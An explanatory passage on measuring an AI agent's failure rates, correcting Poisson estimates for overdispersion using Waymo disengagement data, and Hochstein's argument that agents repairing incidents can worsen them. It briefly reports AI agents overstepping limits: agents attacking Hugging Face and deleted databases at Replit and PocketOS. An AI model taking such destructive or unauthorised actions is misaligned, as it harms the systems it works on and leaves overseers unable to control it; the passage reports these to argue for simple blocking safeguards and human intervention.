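Reliability growth is a fall in the failure rate as a team finds and repairs faults. To measure it, the shop has to divide the number of failures by the number of requests. Suppose it has 14 wrong payments in 60,000 requests one month and 9 in 30,000 the next. The count has fallen by about a third, but the rate has risen from 2.3 to 3 per 10,000 requests.

Failure rates should be measured per occurrence of the fault that triggers the failure. If the agent handles the same number of requests each month but pays twice after 12 of 300 lost responses one month and six of 150 the next, its rate of double payments per request has halved. The rate per lost response is still 4%, so the improvement came from the payment company's network rather than the agent.

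Chance variation can also look like progress, as it did for Waymo in the California self-driving records. Pan, Hong and Xie fitted this model to each company's monthly counts of exits from autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019:

expected events in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate, and β is the monthly change on a logarithmic scale, so a negative β means the rate per mile is falling. Waymo's estimate of β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month. The Poisson model, the usual model for counts, assumes that their variance equals their average. It gave a standard error of 0.011, and on that basis the improvement was of borderline statistical significance.

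But Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as the model assumes. The ratio of actual to expected variance, φ, was 2.03. To allow for this, Pan, Hong and Xie multiplied the standard error by its square root:

0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016

The 95% confidence interval for β is then about −0.052 to 0.010, which includes zero. Between the first month and the last, Waymo's rate could have changed by anything from a 70% fall to a 27% rise within this interval. The data don't show that Waymo failed to improve, and Pan, Hong and Xie recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. After the same correction, Cruise's rate still fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%.

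Even those clear trends are limited evidence of safety. A car can leave autonomous mode without crashing, or behave dangerously without anyone taking over. Changes in the routes or the fleet could also affect the trends.

The refund agent's failures might cluster as well, because one network problem can cause several double payments. Suppose they fall from 12 one month to three the next, with the same number of lost responses in each. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 30 if the failures are independent, but about one time in eight if they cluster with φ = 2. The shop could wait for another month's figures, but repeating the injected test would be faster.

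### When automation makes an incident worse

Each repair and safeguard makes the system more complex, which worries some engineers. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds to a proposal that AI agents handle operational alerts and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. He expects this to work in many cases, but thinks an agent will eventually face a problem it can't handle, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. The people called in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did, perhaps while the agent is still making changes.

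He argues that automation needs to be complex to handle many situations, but that this complexity makes its behaviour hard to understand when something goes wrong. He cites the loss of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as examples of complex control systems behaving unexpectedly. He also expects models to become harder to predict as they improve, and points to the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

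Hochstein predicts such incidents but offers no data on how often they will happen. His argument is also mainly about automation that diagnoses and repairs problems, so it shouldn't be treated as a case against safeguards in general. A spending cap can limit losses without diagnosing the problem, and the two deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS show how much damage can follow when simple limits are missing.

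Simple safeguards can still interact badly, as the masked bug at Anthropic shows. Automatic rollback is also a form of automated repair. If the payment company has an outage, the shop's software might wrongly attribute the failures to the new version and roll it back, then switch again when the old version also fails. The shop should allow one automatic rollback and then wait for a person to step in.

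Hochstein's argument therefore supports preferring safeguards that block or pause over ones that try to fix things. If the shop automates a repair, the repair should use only steps that staff can reverse, and the stop switch should halt the repair software as well as the agent. On a game day, engineers could deliberately trigger the wrong repair and time how long staff take to notice it, stop it and work out what it changed.
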